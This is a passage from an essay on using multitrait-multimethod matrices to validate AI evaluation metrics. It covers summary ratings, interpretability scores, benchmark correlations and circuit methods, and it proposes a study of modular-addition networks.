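If Contreras had used only the first two methods, the questionnaire would have seemed to pass the first criterion. The human ratings cast doubt on that, though the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.042), and Contreras did not correct for having tested other traits. For verbosity, the questionnaire and the human ratings correlated at 0.40. With only 25 models, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. The questionnaire's reliability was at least 0.93 for every trait, so noise in the questionnaire can't explain its poor agreement with the human ratings.

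### Matrices for summaries and benchmarks

Researchers have completed matrices for other kinds of AI metric. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used ratings of news summaries written by 17 models. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. These qualities were the traits, and the experts were the methods. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81. But each expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated nearly as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts were partly rating one underlying quality.

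Xiao and colleagues concentrate on coherence and relevance, but fluency did worse. The first expert's fluency ratings correlated at 0.53 with the second expert's fluency ratings, but at 0.74 with the second expert's relevance ratings. This fails the second criterion, which Campbell and Fiske thought almost too obvious to state. Some of this could be chance, since there were only 17 models.

The matrix also showed a problem with G-Eval, a metric that uses a language model to rate summaries. Its scores for different qualities often correlated above 0.70 with one another. Its coherence score correlated more strongly with the experts' ratings of fluency (0.75) than with their ratings of coherence (0.65).

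Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) came closest to a completed matrix in interpretability in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They scored 100 individual neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder directions in the language model Pythia-70M. They measured faithfulness by how much the output changed when they disturbed a concept's activation, and readability by how similar in meaning the words associated with a concept were. After they discarded four measures with low reliability, the remaining measures of faithfulness correlated at about 0.5 with one another and at 0 to 0.3 with measures of readability.

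Although that looks like good discriminant validity, the matrix can't test the third criterion for this pair because the two traits never share a method. The faithfulness scores come from disturbing the network, and the readability scores come from comparing words. The matrix can test the criterion for a narrower pair of traits, the readability of the words that activate a concept and of the words that the concept promotes in the output. Li and colleagues measured both with the same word-similarity scores, and the two traits correlated below 0.15. Faithfulness scores agreed more when they used the same kind of disturbance or the same measure of output change, which is a sign of method variance.

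The cases in this matrix are concepts inside one network, but validating a metric that sorts networks by mechanism requires a matrix whose cases are networks. Nobody appears to have published a completed matrix for such a metric.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the same logic on a larger scale. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and correlated the models' rankings. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models scored too similarly and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how the models formatted their answers.

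Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept correlated with each other. Safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often correlated weakly even with others for the same concept. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests were much easier to tell apart from those for refusing harmless ones, since the two had a strong negative correlation, as their designers had intended.

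Desai and colleagues also tested for method variance, using benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The coefficient was 0.138 for concept and 0.275 for format. When they grouped the formats into two categories, those with a language model as judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. The result for concept therefore depends on how one defines a format.

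BBQ, a test of social bias, seemed to be in the wrong group. Accuracy on it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Many BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model that reasons badly can give the same wrong answer as a biased one.

These benchmarks don't form a complete matrix, because nobody designed them to measure every concept in every format. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove differences in general ability, which could make all the capability benchmarks correlate. A collection of networks might have the same problem if some were better trained than others.

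### A proposal for circuits

In May 2026 a website called Mechanistic Validity, which names no author, proposed a matrix for circuits. The traits are circuits for different tasks, such as indirect object identification and Greater-Than, and the methods are procedures for finding circuits. Each entry is the overlap between the sets of components in two circuits. The circuits that two procedures find for the same task should overlap more than the circuits that one procedure finds for two different tasks. The site gives instructions for building the matrix but no results.

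This would be a useful way to detect a procedure that picks the same attention heads whatever the task. However, circuits for two tasks may really share heads, so a high overlap may not be caused by the procedure. Overlaps also need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance, as Sheng and Fu found. Since the cases are again components, the matrix can't show whether a score separates networks that work differently.

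The proposal also requires scores that share only a method to correlate more than scores that share nothing, a condition Campbell and Fiske didn't impose. Ideal methods would fail this condition because they would contribute no variance of their own, so the two correlations would be equal.

The site's other claims are worth checking against the original papers. It gives the wrong titles for the papers by Hewitt and Liang and by Sutter and colleagues. It also presents as a proof Sutter and colleagues' experimental finding that flexible maps give near-perfect scores on random networks. In its case study of modular addition, it rates the circuit "Validated", its highest verdict, even though the dispute over Clocks and Pizzas is unsettled.

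### Methods that are not independent

Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree. Gradients and ablation are less independent than they seem, because researchers often use gradients to estimate the effect of an ablation. They multiply the gradient at the original activation by the difference between the replacement value and that activation. The estimate is accurate if the output changes at a constant rate between the two values.

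*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared these estimates with the measured effects of mean ablation in a small transformer trained from five random starting points, and reports correlations of −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. Its explanation is that training brings a network close to a minimum of its loss, where gradients are small and noisy. For example, if the loss is x² and the original activation is x = 0, the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of moving to x = 2 is 0, but the true effect is 4.

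Adding up the gradients at many points along the path fixes the error, and the correlation rose above 0.9995 for every starting point. But by the rules of calculus, this sum equals the ablation effect apart from rounding, so the near-perfect agreement confirms the arithmetic and adds no evidence about the mechanism. The two scores would therefore count as a single method in the matrix.

Results from a single method can also vary a lot with how it is applied. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) examined four scores for automatic explanations of autoencoder latents in two language models. When the source of the example texts changed, agreement between the old and new scores was only 0.02 to 0.41, on a scale where values below 0.5 count as poor. Together, choices like this produced more variance than the design of the autoencoder did. A matrix with a single column for "automatic explanations"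 would therefore partly measure one laboratory's choice of texts. Zero ablation and resampling should also have separate columns, because they ranked circuits so differently in the tests by Geng and colleagues.

### Newer statistics for the matrix

Campbell and Fiske compared raw correlations by eye. Psychologists later tried to estimate the trait and method contributions directly, with a factor model in which

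score = trait loading × trait + method loading × method + noise.

In the most general version, the traits can correlate with one another and so can the methods. Two traits and two methods then require eight loadings and two correlations, but the matrix contains only six correlations from which to estimate these ten unknowns. Three traits and three methods give 24 unknowns and 36 correlations, which should be enough. However, *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the calculation often fails to converge or produces impossible results such as negative variances. This happens even with simulated data designed to fit the model. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict how method effects are modeled, and experts disagree about which version to use.

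Marsh and colleagues return to the original criteria and improve the measurements. Where they can, they measure each trait–method combination with several items and use the agreement between items to remove noise from the correlations. They test each criterion as a difference between average correlations, with a standard error. They also list a fifth criterion, that the average correlation between traits should be similar for every method.

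The data came from 18,047 schoolchildren in four countries. The traits were self-concept, two kinds of motivation, achievement and aspirations. Five school subjects took the place of methods. The same trait in two subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. This was 0.28 higher than the correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the correlation between different traits in the same subject. In mathematics, the second difference was 0.00.

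Marsh and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, since a pupil's attitude to mathematics is real rather than a measurement error. They argue that researchers should analyse both sides of the matrix in the same way before deciding which is the nuisance. The difference between gradients and ablation could also be real. A gradient measures the response to a tiny change and an ablation measures the response to a large one, so a network could be sensitive to a component without needing it. A matrix like B might then mean that "reliance on mechanism X" is two properties, just as preference for texture and reliance on texture turned out to be separate.

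### A matrix for modular addition

The networks for modular addition take little compute to train, and researchers already have competing scores for them, so they would be a good place to start. The main trait could be *additivity*, how far a network's answers depend only on the sum of its two embeddings. Additivity is high in Pizzas and low in Clocks. The other two traits would be output confidence and the number of frequencies the network uses, because both might affect the existing scores. Each trait needs a score from each method.

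| Trait | Outputs | Gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | Distance irrelevance, reversed | Gradient symmetricity | How much accuracy depends on a − b when only one circle remains |
| Confidence | Gap between the right answer's logit and the next highest | How little the right answer's probability changes with small shifts in the embeddings | Share of neurons one can delete before accuracy falls below 90% |
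| Frequencies in use | Number needed to explain 95% of the variance in the logits | Number needed to explain 95% of the variance in the gradients | Number whose removal lowers accuracy by at least 1 point |

These methods are only partly independent. Distance irrelevance and the ablation score for additivity both depend on how performance varies with a − b, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than if either one agreed with gradient symmetricity.

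A reasonable plan would be to train 300 networks that get every sum right with p = 59. Half could be transformers with ordinary attention and half MLP-Concat networks, with two widths of each, giving four groups of 75. All should have the same learning rate, weight decay and batch size. MLP-Add networks would not be useful because their gradient symmetricity never varies. The researcher should keep the networks that Zhong's circularity filter would reject, since a metric that works only after filtering is much less useful.

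This design holds accuracy, architecture and width constant within each group, so the researcher should calculate correlations within groups and then average them. They should also record weight size and the number of training steps, and correlate both with all nine scores. Computing each score on three separate samples of inputs would provide the multiple measurements that Marsh and colleagues recommend. With 300 networks, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.67, and a difference between correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 would be detected nearly nine times in ten.

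The traits can be related. Pizzas depend on having several circles, so additivity may well correlate with using more frequencies. If so, the fourth criterion requires that correlation to appear with every method. If it appeared only among the gradient scores, it would probably be an artifact of the gradient method.

The researcher should decide before training what would count as failure. Gradient symmetricity would fail if its average correlation with the other two additivity scores were no higher than its average correlation with the other two gradient scores. If those averages were 0.25 and 0.55, for example, the score would mostly reflect something that gradients have in common, and researchers should stop using it to sort Clocks from Pizzas. If the confidence interval for the difference ran from well below zero to well above it, the experiment would have been too small to determine whether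 the score had failed.

The main worry about distance irrelevance is that it may reflect confidence, since the score of a near-perfect Clock depends only on small imperfections in its logits. It would count against the metric if it correlated as highly with the logit gap as with gradient symmetricity, or more highly with the size of the weights than with either of the other additivity scores.

Even if both metrics passed, the three additivity scores could be correlated because they all measure something other than additivity. To check, the researcher could build networks by hand from simple neurons, choosing how closely the phases align in each, and see whether all three scores rise with the alignment.

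### When the trait is a class

Correlations are designed for traits that vary by degree. If Clocks and Pizzas were separate classes, with no relevant differences within each class, the correlation between two metrics would depend on how many of each the researcher happened to train. Suppose that on both metrics the class means are three standard deviations apart and the noise within classes is unrelated. If a share p of the networks are Pizzas, the correlation is

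9p(1 − p) / (1 + 9p(1 − p)).

With equal numbers of Clocks and Pizzas, the correlation is 0.69. If only 5 per cent are Pizzas, it is 0.30, although each metric separates the classes just as well. These values resemble the validity diagonals of matrices A and B, respectively. A low correlation in a group with few Pizzas is therefore weak evidence against a metric, and the researcher should adjust the training, for example by varying the attention rate, until both ends of the scale are well represented.

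A high correlation doesn't show that the classes exist, since a continuum can produce the same 0.69. The taxometric tests could use the same 300 networks. Another option is to compare networks in pairs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) studies how to determine whether two models share an interpretation. Its test applies to pairs, so it couldn't fill a column of the matrix, but two networks that count as equivalent should have similar additivity scores. If the networks also fell into separate groups, with few equivalent pairs between groups, that would be evidence of classes that didn't depend on the choice of cut-off.
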